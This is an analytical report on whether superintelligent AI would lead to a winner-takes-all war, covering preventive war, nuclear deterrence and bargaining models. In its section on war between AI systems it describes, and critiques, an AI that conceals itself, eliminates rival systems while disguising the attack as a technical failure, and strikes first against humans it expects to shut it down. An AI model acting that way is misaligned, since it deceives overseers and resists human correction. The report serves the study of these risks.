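# Would superintelligent AI lead to a decisive, winner-takes-all war?

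## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Superintelligent AI is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would far exceed people at nearly every kind of mental work. Many writers on AI and international security expect states to compete for it, with the United States and China in front, and some argue that the competition could end in war. They reason that the first state to control superintelligence could use it to invent weapons and plan campaigns that no other state could resist, not even a nuclear power. It would be rational for that state to attack, because it would win at little risk to itself and its lead might not last. Its rivals can work this out too, and may prefer to attack while they still have a chance. The winner would take everything, because no one could challenge it again.

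"Winner-takes-all" more often describes the race to build the technology than a war over it. For example, the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the phrase to the pressure on Washington and Beijing to go ahead with AI that both consider unsafe. The claim about war goes further, since a state can race for years without attacking anyone.

### The premises

Set out in order, the argument has four premises:

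1. Superintelligence would give the first state to control it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.
2. That state could know beforehand that it would win.
3. When victory is nearly certain and cheap, attacking is the rational choice. (How certain and how cheap depends on a decision rule that compares attacking with waiting.)
4. Rivals can foresee all of this, and so have reason to attack first.

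The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib come close to this reasoning in a short article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). They write that a country with advanced AI might be able to defeat every other country at once, and that this could tempt it into a war of conquest before its rivals catch up. They raise this as a possibility, but they doubt that AI would cancel the protection that nuclear weapons give.

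The premises lead to two different wars. In one, the leading state attacks after it has superintelligence, and its advantage makes the war decisive. In the other, a trailing state attacks before superintelligence exists, while every nuclear arsenal still works, and no one is guaranteed to win. This second war also requires fewer conditions, because the trailing state's leaders need only believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to become unbeatable. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst, argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, that what decision-makers expect of the technology matters more for peace than how fast it really advances.

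### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, but authors define it differently. Goldstein and Salib use the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable" work. Mueller also requires that AGI be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own, because that ability is what leads enthusiasts to predict explosive growth and transformed armies. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same RAND collection, uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, so that his arguments will apply whichever of them a reader has in mind.

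These choices affect the argument. A machine that does most office work better than people would make a state richer and its army more efficient, but it would not obviously enable the state to defeat a nuclear power. A writer who uses "AGI" both for this machine and for one that could make such a victory possible can switch from the first meaning to the second without noticing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and this report uses the word in that sense. An older definition, in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), requires both that the AI greatly outstrip human cognition and that it be capable of bringing about revolutionary technological and economic advances, in many sectors, much faster than civilisation now produces them. The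 paper describes early versions building better ones, an "intelligence explosion" that then speeds up all other research. An AI that could not greatly speed up technological progress would not count as superintelligent under this definition, so the definition already includes part of the first premise. The 2025 definition separates being very intelligent from being able to turn that intelligence into working weapons, and in practice an AI might have the first without the second.

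Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. In Kreps and colleagues, he calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder and suggests asking what such a machine could not do. The laws of physics and missing information would both limit it. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, no intelligence can foresee the choice before the order goes out.

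### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom was asking whether a single AI project, which could be run by a government, a company or a small team, would get to dictate the future. His answer depended on the gap between the leading project and the next one. The faster the leader's AI improves, the larger the lead in capability it gains from a head start of a few months.

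Bostrom also distinguished having the advantage from using it. A project that used it successfully would create what he called a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level worldwide, strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. The claim about war requires both that a state could dominate and that it would choose to do so by force.

Some later writers deliberately include willingness in the definition. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first in a series of online essays on how a state or group might gain such a lead, counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, while continuing to develop its own. There is a case for this, since a weapon that kills nearly everyone on Earth is no advantage to a democracy that would never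 use it. But under this definition, calling an advantage decisive already assumes that its holder is ready to act, which is one of the things in dispute, so Bostrom's version is better for testing the claim.

The essay usefully distinguishes capabilities that still work once rivals know about them from those that work only in secret. If a state can reveal its weapon without making it ineffective, the threat alone may make rivals submit, so a decisive advantage need not lead to a decisive war. If rivals could neutralise the weapon once they knew of it, the state has to use it to benefit from it.

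Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Hendrycks and his co-authors draw a similar distinction in military terms. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower others in conventional war or cripple their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that deterrent too. Only a strategic monopoly fits the claim, at least where the victim has a secure nuclear arsenal.

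### Windows, and two kinds of early attack

A window of opportunity is a period in which a state can win a war that it could not win later. The claim involves two windows. The leading state's window opens when it gains superintelligence and closes when a rival gains it too. The trailing state's window is already open and closes when the leader gains superintelligence. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes the closest precedent, the years just after 1945, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew that Soviet scientists were working to end the monopoly.

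A state that strikes early may be making a preemptive or a preventive attack. In a preemptive attack, it strikes because it believes the other side is about to strike. The textbook case is June 1967, when Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground while the Egyptian army was massed in the Sinai desert, although historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked. In a preventive attack, no enemy attack is imminent, but the state expects the balance of power to be worse for it later and would rather fight now. In June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started up, because the Israeli government feared that Iraq would one day use it to make a nuclear bomb.

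Mueller observes that a preemptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not. Reassurance that no attack is coming can stop a preemptive war, but it does little to stop a preventive one, because the fear is about what the other side will be able to do in several years.

Much of the writing on AI confuses "preemptive" with "preventive". Goldstein and Salib describe an AI-equipped conqueror as attacking "preemptively", though nobody is about to attack it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses "pre-emptive war" for a war to keep an adversary from reaching superintelligence, which would be preventive. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the sabotage they describe "preventive", while TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out the same proposal for a general audience, calls it "preemptive".

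On the stricter usage, both wars in the claim are preventive. The trailing state attacks to stop a rival from pulling away, and the leader attacks to stop its rivals from catching up. A crisis could still lead to a preemptive attack. If the leading state learned that a rival was preparing to bomb its data centres and bombed the rival's missile bases first, that attack would be preemptive, even though a preventive motive had started the crisis.

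### How mutually assured destruction works

Two states live under mutually assured destruction when each can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The opening attack is called a first strike, and the retaliation a second strike. A disarming first strike aims to destroy the victim's nuclear forces before they can be used. Deterrence depends on the number of weapons that would survive such a strike, which may be far smaller than the number a country owns. A large arsenal parked on a few known airfields therefore deters less than a small one that the enemy cannot find.

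Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons were new because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, not because of their size. Before 1945, a state generally had to defeat the army before it could do the most damage it could to the cities. A nuclear state that is losing on the battlefield can still ruin the winner.

For this reason nuclear states hide and scatter their forces. The United States divides its own into a "triad" of land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. An attacker knows where the silos and air bases are but not where the submarines are, and Russia and China also have missiles on vehicles that move around. A disarming strike has to find all of these at about the same time. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten hidden launchers, and the chances are independent, it has about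 a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of destroying all ten, and about a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. A single missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

That sum depends heavily on the hunts being independent, so that each may fail in its own way. A single discovery might instead expose every target at once. This is why there is interest in AI that could pinpoint mobile launchers, and in what Hendrycks and his co-authors call a "transparent ocean", where sensors are good enough to reveal submarines wherever they are.

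According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, leaders must also be able and willing to order retaliation with the surviving weapons, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way that matters to it. An attack that killed the whole leadership might leave no one to order retaliation, and shelters or missile defences might keep it from doing harm that matters to the attacker. An attacker that escapes all retaliation has broken mutually assured destruction, whichever condition failed.

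Missile defence can be as destabilising as a weapon, even though it kills nobody. A shield that can stop 50 warheads is nearly useless against an enemy with 1,000. But if its owner first destroys 950 of them on the ground, the shield can stop the 50 that remain. The enemy therefore has to treat the shield as half of a plan for attack, whatever the owner intends, and will look for a way round it. Fearon's current example is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Russian worries about American missile defence, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited such defences, appear to have contributed to its development.

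A weapon that could disarm the other side creates the same fear more directly. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early, and its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. Fearon thinks this mutual fear is more likely to lead to nuclear war than a leader calmly deciding to try a disarming strike.

### The four positions

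Some writers hold that the leading state may strike first. Goldstein and Salib give the clearest short statement of this idea, but present it only as a possibility. Others expect the state that is falling behind to strike first. The LessWrong post argues that such a war could be rational because a state with superintelligence could not credibly promise to leave its rivals alone, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Fearon replies that a well-hidden nuclear arsenal would still deter invasion, whoever built superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superintelligence might overturn the nuclear balance, but argue that states can deter one another from pursuing it by threatening to sabotage any such project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

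## The case that the leading state would strike first

Writers who describe a first strike by the leading state mostly do so as a warning. Goldstein and Salib start from a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that advanced AI will put a "country of geniuses" in every data centre. They ask what the Allies could have built in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers instead of one. A state with such AI could use it to perfect hypersonic missiles, fly millions of combat drones and break into an enemy's computer networks, and these advantages might tempt it to attack before its rivals catch up. If its AI could also disable other countries' nuclear weapons, the state would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex territory by threatening annihilation.

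### Aschenbrenner's military argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case with much more confidence in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

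Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, each calendar year would bring at least ten years' worth of new weapons, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if AI improved fast enough.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War cannot show that a technological lead defeats a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner argues separately that it would. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces from inside the enemy's country, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He says the leading state could then destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". He gives no odds for these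 inventions, and he grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did when it offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for non-proliferation. He does not urge it to attack anyone. He fears conquest by a dictatorship, above all the Chinese Communist Party. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his essay against later events, finds its forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Those forecasts do not test his claim about disarming a nuclear power, because it depends on weapons that do not exist.

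The suddenness of a lead may matter as much as its size. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, nuclear technology improved in steps small enough for the other side to adapt to each one. The essay considers a scenario in which the United States acquired a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets diversified their forces, and Moscow would have been tempted to attack first. AI that automated military research could produce a similar jump, or a much larger one.

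### When a strike is worth the risk

A state that could probably win a war still has to decide whether to start it. Suppose a strike succeeds with probability *p*. Success is worth *V* to the attacker, failure costs it *L*, and waiting is worth *W*, all on one scale that starts from the state's position today. On average a strike brings *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The state does better by striking than by waiting when

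*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *W*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*L* + *W*) / (*V* + *L*).

Let *V* be 100, and let *L* be 1,000, since losing several cities would hurt a state far more than dominating its rivals would help it. Let *W* be 50, because a state with the best AI would also grow richer and stronger in peacetime. The threshold is then 1,050 divided by 1,100, or about 95 per cent, which means the odds of success must be better than 21 to 1. It is so high because, compared with waiting, success gains the state only 50, while failure leaves it 1,050 worse off.

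These numbers are invented, and the threshold moves a good deal when they change:

| Change to the example | *V* | *L* | *W* | Strike if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 95.5% |
| Failure costs ten times as much | 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Failure costs a tenth as much | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75% |
| Waiting brings nothing | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 90.9% |
| Waiting brings a heavy loss | 100 | 1,000 | −500 | 45.5% |
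| Waiting is as good as winning | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | Never |

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives almost the same rule for a nuclear standoff. Tan sets the value of waiting at zero and adds a cost, *I*, of mounting the strike. In the notation above, this gives a threshold of (*L* + *I*)/(*V* + *L*), so a cost of attacking raises the threshold in the same way as a benefit of waiting.

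Tan contrasts this standoff with the race to build AGI. A state can avoid the damage from a failed strike by leaving its nuclear rival alone, so the more damage the rival can do, the more cautious the state becomes. An AI that escaped its makers' control would harm both competitors, whichever released it, so staying out of the race gives no protection. In Tan's model, the size of that disaster therefore deters neither side. A government might race recklessly for superintelligence and still hesitate to use it against a nuclear power.

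A 95 per cent threshold refers to the chance that the whole operation works. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* describes even a "95% effective" first-strike capability as a massive gamble. If that figure means the share of weapons destroyed, the strike has failed, since about 30 of China's roughly 600 nuclear warheads would survive. For the ten hidden launchers in the earlier example, a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all requires a chance of about 99.5 per cent against each one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead might make such an attack possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

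### What a perfect forecaster would change

That conclusion depends on the attacker being uncertain, and in some versions of the argument, superintelligence would remove that uncertainty. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that any machine could, because AGI might find the best option available but its outcome would still be uncertain. Suppose, though, that the leading state could use a machine to learn in advance whether a strike would succeed.

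A state whose leaders correctly put the chance of success at 60 per cent would never attack without the machine. On the original numbers, a strike is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1,000, or −340, against 50 for waiting. With the machine, they attack whenever it forecasts success, which happens in 60 per cent of cases, and otherwise they wait. Their average result is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50, or 80. The state does better than it did at peace and never loses a war, but the chance of war rises from zero to 60 per cent.

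A state that puts its chance of success at 97 per cent is already over the threshold for attacking and would have attacked without the machine's help. With that help, it holds back in the 3 per cent of cases where the attack would have failed, so war becomes slightly less likely.

A state with a perfect forecaster would attack if it foresaw success and hold back if it foresaw failure, so its chance of going to war would equal its chance of success. Without the forecaster, it would attack only if its chance of success was above some threshold. Perfect forecasts therefore make war more likely for states below the threshold and less likely for states above it. Failure against a nuclear power would be so disastrous that nearly every state is below the threshold, so if nothing else changed, perfect forecasts would lead to many more wars than they prevented.

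An imperfect machine could still lead the state at 60 per cent to attack. If the machine were equally reliable at identifying successes and failures, the state would act on a forecast of success as long as the machine was right more than 14 times in 15 (about 93 per cent of the time). If it was right only 90 per cent of the time, the state would not attack.

The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody states this reasoning about certainty most plainly, in a March 2025 EA Forum essay that applies it to a war between AI systems. In the essay, the attacking system prepares in secret and strikes "at the moment of absolute certainty". It delays if it cannot confirm that it has found every copy of its rival. Neither Goldstein and Salib nor Aschenbrenner sets out this reasoning about certainty.

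### Why the leader might wait

The decision rule also contains an objection to the argument. If *W* is at least as large as *V*, the threshold is 100 per cent or higher, and no forecast can justify a strike. This would be the case if the leading state could gain as much by waiting as by war.

A state whose lead is growing needs a strong reason to strike now, because it could strike later at better odds. Suppose its chance of success is 96 per cent today and will be 99 per cent in a year, because its AI is improving faster than anyone else's. On the original numbers, a strike today is worth 56 and a strike next year 89. But a rival might catch up in the meantime. If the leader would then still have its peacetime value of 50, it should wait unless the chance of being caught is above about 85 per cent. If it would have nothing, the threshold falls to about 37 per cent.

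The leading state might also never need to strike. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, another online essay, considers a state whose AI improves so fast that its lead becomes permanent. It concludes that this would probably end the possibility of war, because the state could persuade or coerce everyone else. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how coercion might work against a nuclear power. The leading state builds up overwhelming conventional forces and asks for one concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. For example, the United States might press China to accept Taiwan's independence while using propaganda to convince the Chinese elite that they could not win a war over the island. A leading state might also use deniable attacks to slow a rival's industry and research, or outgrow the rival. The essay predicts that Russia would be vulnerable to this strategy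 because, despite its large arsenal, it has almost no ability to compete in AI.

Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons protect a country only where it can credibly threaten to use them. They doubt that the United States could credibly do so over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state with AGI could win proxy wars and limited conflicts of this kind while every nuclear arsenal remained intact. Aschenbrenner's plan to enforce safety rules from a position of strength is also a form of coercion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a state could gain a decisive advantage through propaganda and persuasion alone.

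Coercion also risks war. Nobody can say in advance which concession a government would treat as a threat to its survival, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* warns that a national leader may tolerate a great deal and then react violently to something minor. Coercion also depends on the rival believing that it would lose a war. A forecast of certain victory would help the leading state to attack, but it would help to extract concessions only if the rival could see and trust it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can help an outsider to estimate a data centre's capacity, but that finding out from afar which algorithms are running inside is much harder.

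So the argument depends on the leading state's advantage being temporary. Theft could end it. Aschenbrenner thinks that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished system, from American laboratories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a survey of these fears, cites several writers who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

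Rivals could also use the time to protect their nuclear forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China, which has its own AI industry, will keep strengthening its ability to retaliate while the United States hesitates. Goldstein and Salib think more countries might adopt "dead hand" systems, which would launch their missiles automatically. The leader's chance of a successful strike could therefore fall even as its lead in AI grew.

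Fear of what a rival might invent could have the same effect. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that if new weapons favoured the attacker, even a state that was clearly ahead might strike to stop others from developing them. It adds that a state far enough ahead to escape retaliation might not be deterred from taking control. The need for secrecy can add to the pressure because, according to the essay, a state may be unable to use a new technology on a small scale without giving its adversaries a chance to learn and respond.

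A lead that is about to disappear gives a state a reason to strike first, but such a lead is often small. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme. The size of the capability gap is what matters, and a China with AI nearly as good would probably remain a great power. If a rival is catching up gradually, the leader may no longer be able to win by the time it has a reason to hurry. To have both the motive and the means, the leader needs an advantage that is large today and likely to vanish quickly. The theft of a finished system would create that situation, and a rival's plan to scatter and hide its missiles might too.

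### War between AI systems

Most of these calculations assume that a failed attack would hurt the attacker far more than a successful one would help it. That is plausible for a government that wants to protect its people, but may not be true of an AI acting for itself. A comment under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI could spread its hardware over many sites and restore destroyed copies from backups. It might accept the loss of 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild without opposition. If *L* falls from 1,000 to 10 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from about 95 per cent to about 55 per cent.

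The reply to the comment extends the point to states. An attacker that cares less about immediate damage needs a smaller advantage, so an authoritarian government might need a smaller one than a democratic government would. A government whose factories and army no longer depended on human labour could also become more willing to put its citizens at risk, especially if its leaders were safe.

AI systems might also lack human caution. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to machines. People hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a tenth more. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would stake everything it had on any better-than-even chance of doubling it.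 But superior intelligence alone would not give an AI such a goal, which depends on how people build and train it.

A. Nobody's essay takes the idea furthest, describing an AI that hides its existence while it maps its rival's processors, network connections and backups. It then destroys all of them within seconds, using hacked robots or drones against any offline storage, and makes the result look like a technical failure. According to the essay, AI systems could not keep the peace by agreement, because a single system determined to eliminate the others would force the rest to attack first.

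This last step does not follow. One aggressive system gives the others a reason to defend themselves and perhaps to join forces against it, but attacking a peaceful system would not stop the aggressor. An AI would also have to weigh each attack's chance of success against its likely losses, as a state would. The essay assumes that an AI would see any possible competitor as a threat worth eliminating. Systems with compatible goals, or with little interest in their own survival, would have much less reason to fight.

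Its assumptions about detection are just as demanding. To be certain of success, the attacker must know every place where its rival is running or stored. It can hardly learn this without breaking into well-guarded systems, and each intrusion may expose it. If it guesses instead to stay hidden, it lacks the certainty that was supposed to trigger the strike. Backups make the attacker less afraid of retaliation, but they also make the victim harder to destroy, so *p* falls along with *L*. A. Nobody concedes that hidden copies might survive and that the winner might have to keep hunting for them, which would be a long campaign rather than a single decisive blow.

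A war of this kind also requires at least two superintelligent systems that act independently of human governments. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, leave open whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several. Even if there were several, they would depend on people for electricity and replacement chips until machines could supply these, so they would have reason to avoid a war that killed those people.

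If there were only one superintelligent AI, its opponent could be humanity. Rendall and colleagues describe how people might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expected them to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

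## The case that the state falling behind would strike first

A trailing state that used force to stop a rival from building superintelligence would have to attack while the rival's army, economy and nuclear weapons were intact. It could expect heavy losses even if the attack succeeded. A general theory of why states go to war explains how attacking could still be its best choice.

### Why states fight when they could settle

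Fearon set out the theory in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so he asked why two states would fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the damage. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side would suffer damage worth 10 in a war. On average, war is worth 60 to the stronger state (70 − 10) and 20 to the weaker (30 − 10). If the stronger state takes anything between 60 and 80 by agreement, both do better than by fighting. The damage from war creates this range of possible bargains, however unequal the two states are.

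Fearon gave two main reasons why states might still fail to reach a bargain. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, and has reason to exaggerate them. The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain exists but one side cannot bind itself to keep it. He was less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, because states can usually trade one issue for another.

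A shift in power creates a commitment problem. The rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but no court will enforce that promise. Even if its present leaders mean to keep their word, they cannot bind their successors or their own future decisions. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a short teaching page, notes that the two states will reach a settlement once the shift is over, since war would still be destructive. But that settlement may be so bad for the declining state that it prefers to fight now, despite the damage.

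The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that whether concessions can keep the peace depends on how quickly power shifts. A rising state can make concessions now to compensate its rival for later losses, and a series of them can prevent war if the shift is slow. But the rising state can concede only what it has, which won't be enough if power shifts far enough in one step.

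### A worked example

Suppose everything the two states dispute is worth 1 in total, with 1 − *d* of it at stake now and *d* in the future. If the trailing state fights now, it wins everything with probability *p*₁ and suffers losses worth *c*, so fighting is worth *p*₁ − *c*. If it waits, its chance of winning a later war is *p*₂.

To keep the peace today, the leading state can concede at most everything now in dispute, which is worth 1 − *d*. Later it will concede only what the trailing state could gain by fighting, *p*₂ − *c*, or nothing if the trailing state would then rather submit than fight. The trailing state therefore fights now if

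*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *p*₂ − *c*).

The table uses invented numbers, with most of the weight on the future (*d* = 0.9) and an even chance that the trailing state would win a war today (*p*₁ = 0.5).

| Case | *p*₂ | *c* | Value of submission | Fighting now | Best peace | Fights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Slight decline | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.325 | No |
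| Steep decline, costly war | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| The same, but submission is harmful | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Yes |
| War costs twice what is at stake | 0.05 | 2.00 | −0.1 | −1.50 | 0.01 | No |

A trailing state that expects its chance of victory to fall from 50 to 5 per cent will fight before that happens. If it expects a fall only to 45 per cent, the leading state can offer it enough to keep the peace. A higher cost of war, *c*, also helps keep the peace, and once *c* reaches 0.40, the trailing state will not fight however steep the decline it expects, as long as submission is worth zero.

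A value of zero means the trailing state loses everything in dispute but is otherwise no worse off. Leaders who expected occupation, or their own deaths, would put the value of submission below zero, and that number would replace the zero in the formula. At *c* = 0.45, a value of −0.1 is enough for war to occur again in the model.

The harm from a nuclear war could far exceed the value of anything the two states were arguing about. If *c* is 2, the trailing state fights only if submission is worth less than about −1.78, so its leaders would have to consider submission almost as bad as the nuclear war.

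The example also illustrates Powell's point about speed. At *c* = 0.20, war follows if the trailing state's chance of victory falls by more than about 8 percentage points in a single step. But if it falls from 50 to 5 per cent in nine equal steps, each as long as the "present" in the example, the leading state can offer enough to keep the peace at each step.

### Why superintelligence would make promises hard to believe

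States usually keep treaties because other countries can respond to a violation by retaliating, stopping trade or forming an alliance against the offender. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from any of this. If it had earlier promised to respect its rivals' independence, only its own goodwill would hold it to the promise.

The trailing state would object to a rival's superintelligence because it could leave the state at that rival's mercy. If the leading state could guarantee that it would share the new wealth and leave others alone, its rivals would much rather accept than risk a nuclear war. Without that guarantee, they face the steep decline in the first row of the table. IAPS restates the argument for deterrence by sabotage from a similar premise, that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence.

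In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning against Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence first. They argue that the case for racing assumes both that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states are rational, concerned above all with survival, and aware of what is at stake. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but argue that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk war to stop it.

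They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not have understood what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- It might keep its progress secret. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
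- Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. The race would then have to be dangerously close, leaving the United States no spare time to make its system safe.

The list leaves out the harm a war would do. A rival could understand superintelligence, see the American project clearly and expect to lose the race, yet still hold back because it thought war would be worse than submission. Katzke and Futerman recognise that provoking full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for a rival as letting the project finish, but they argue that the rival might expect a limited attack not to escalate. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to destroy enough of them to remove the American lead.

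So their argument depends on whether leaders would believe they could control escalation. As evidence that trailing states might attack, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build radically transformative AI, in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A war game can show that players find a move tempting, but it is weaker evidence of what a government would do with its own cities at risk.

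A limited attack would also achieve much less than the victory in the worked example, where the trailing state wins everything in dispute if its war succeeds. Bombing data centres might only delay the rival, which could rebuild them in better-protected places, and the trailing state would soon face the same decision again. It could count only on gaining time, so the attack would not settle who eventually dominated.

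A trailing state has less reason to strike soon if it can steal the leader's research, because it can then keep up without a war, and its chance of winning one later stays close to its chance now. Katzke and Futerman conclude that good security at an American project may therefore provoke an attack, while poor security would let rivals keep pace. Tight security could also make an attack easier by concentrating the project in a few places that one strike could destroy.

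The argument also depends heavily on timing. If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to catch up, and the leading state can compensate them along the way. If the decisive leap comes without warning, rivals get no chance to strike. The motive is strongest when leaders can foresee a sudden leap and tell which project will produce it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a slow but unstoppable lead would be dangerous too, because the losing states would know the result long before it arrived. That would give them plenty of time to act, but also time to bargain.

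### RAND's assessment

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask how strong these pressures would be in practice. They use "AGI" in the usual broad sense and consider its political effects if rapid progress continues. RAND has since published a new version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

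The study uses four variables, which Clark's AI newsletter quotes from the later version (*Import AI 430*, 2025). The first is the shift leaders expect in the balance of power. The next two are the effectiveness and cost of the available ways to prevent that shift. The last is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger. These correspond roughly to the terms of the worked example: the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₂, the size of *p*₁, the cost *c*, and the value of submission.

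According to the study, a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to get it will keep its lead. Even then, they might attack only if they also believed that force could stop the shift in power without starting a general war that left them just as badly off.

The study examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The second finding weakens the case that the trailing state would strike first, because that state would be attacking to prevent a monopoly.

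The variables suggest several reasons for the difference. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, while a trailing state has to guess. The owner can also use AGI to plan its attack and defend itself, while the trailing state must attack the stronger side without it. Suppose the owner would have a 90 per cent chance of winning now and a 50 per cent chance once its rival caught up. At *c* = 0.45, the owner would still fight (0.45 against 0.145), but the trailing state in the table would not.

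Doubt about the technology, which nobody has built yet, also has a large effect. Suppose the trailing state is unsure whether its chances will collapse at all. At *c* = 0.20, it fights if it puts the probability of a collapse above about 26 per cent. At *c* = 0.35, it needs to be more than 63 per cent sure. The more harm a war would do, the more confident leaders have to be in the forecast before they fight.

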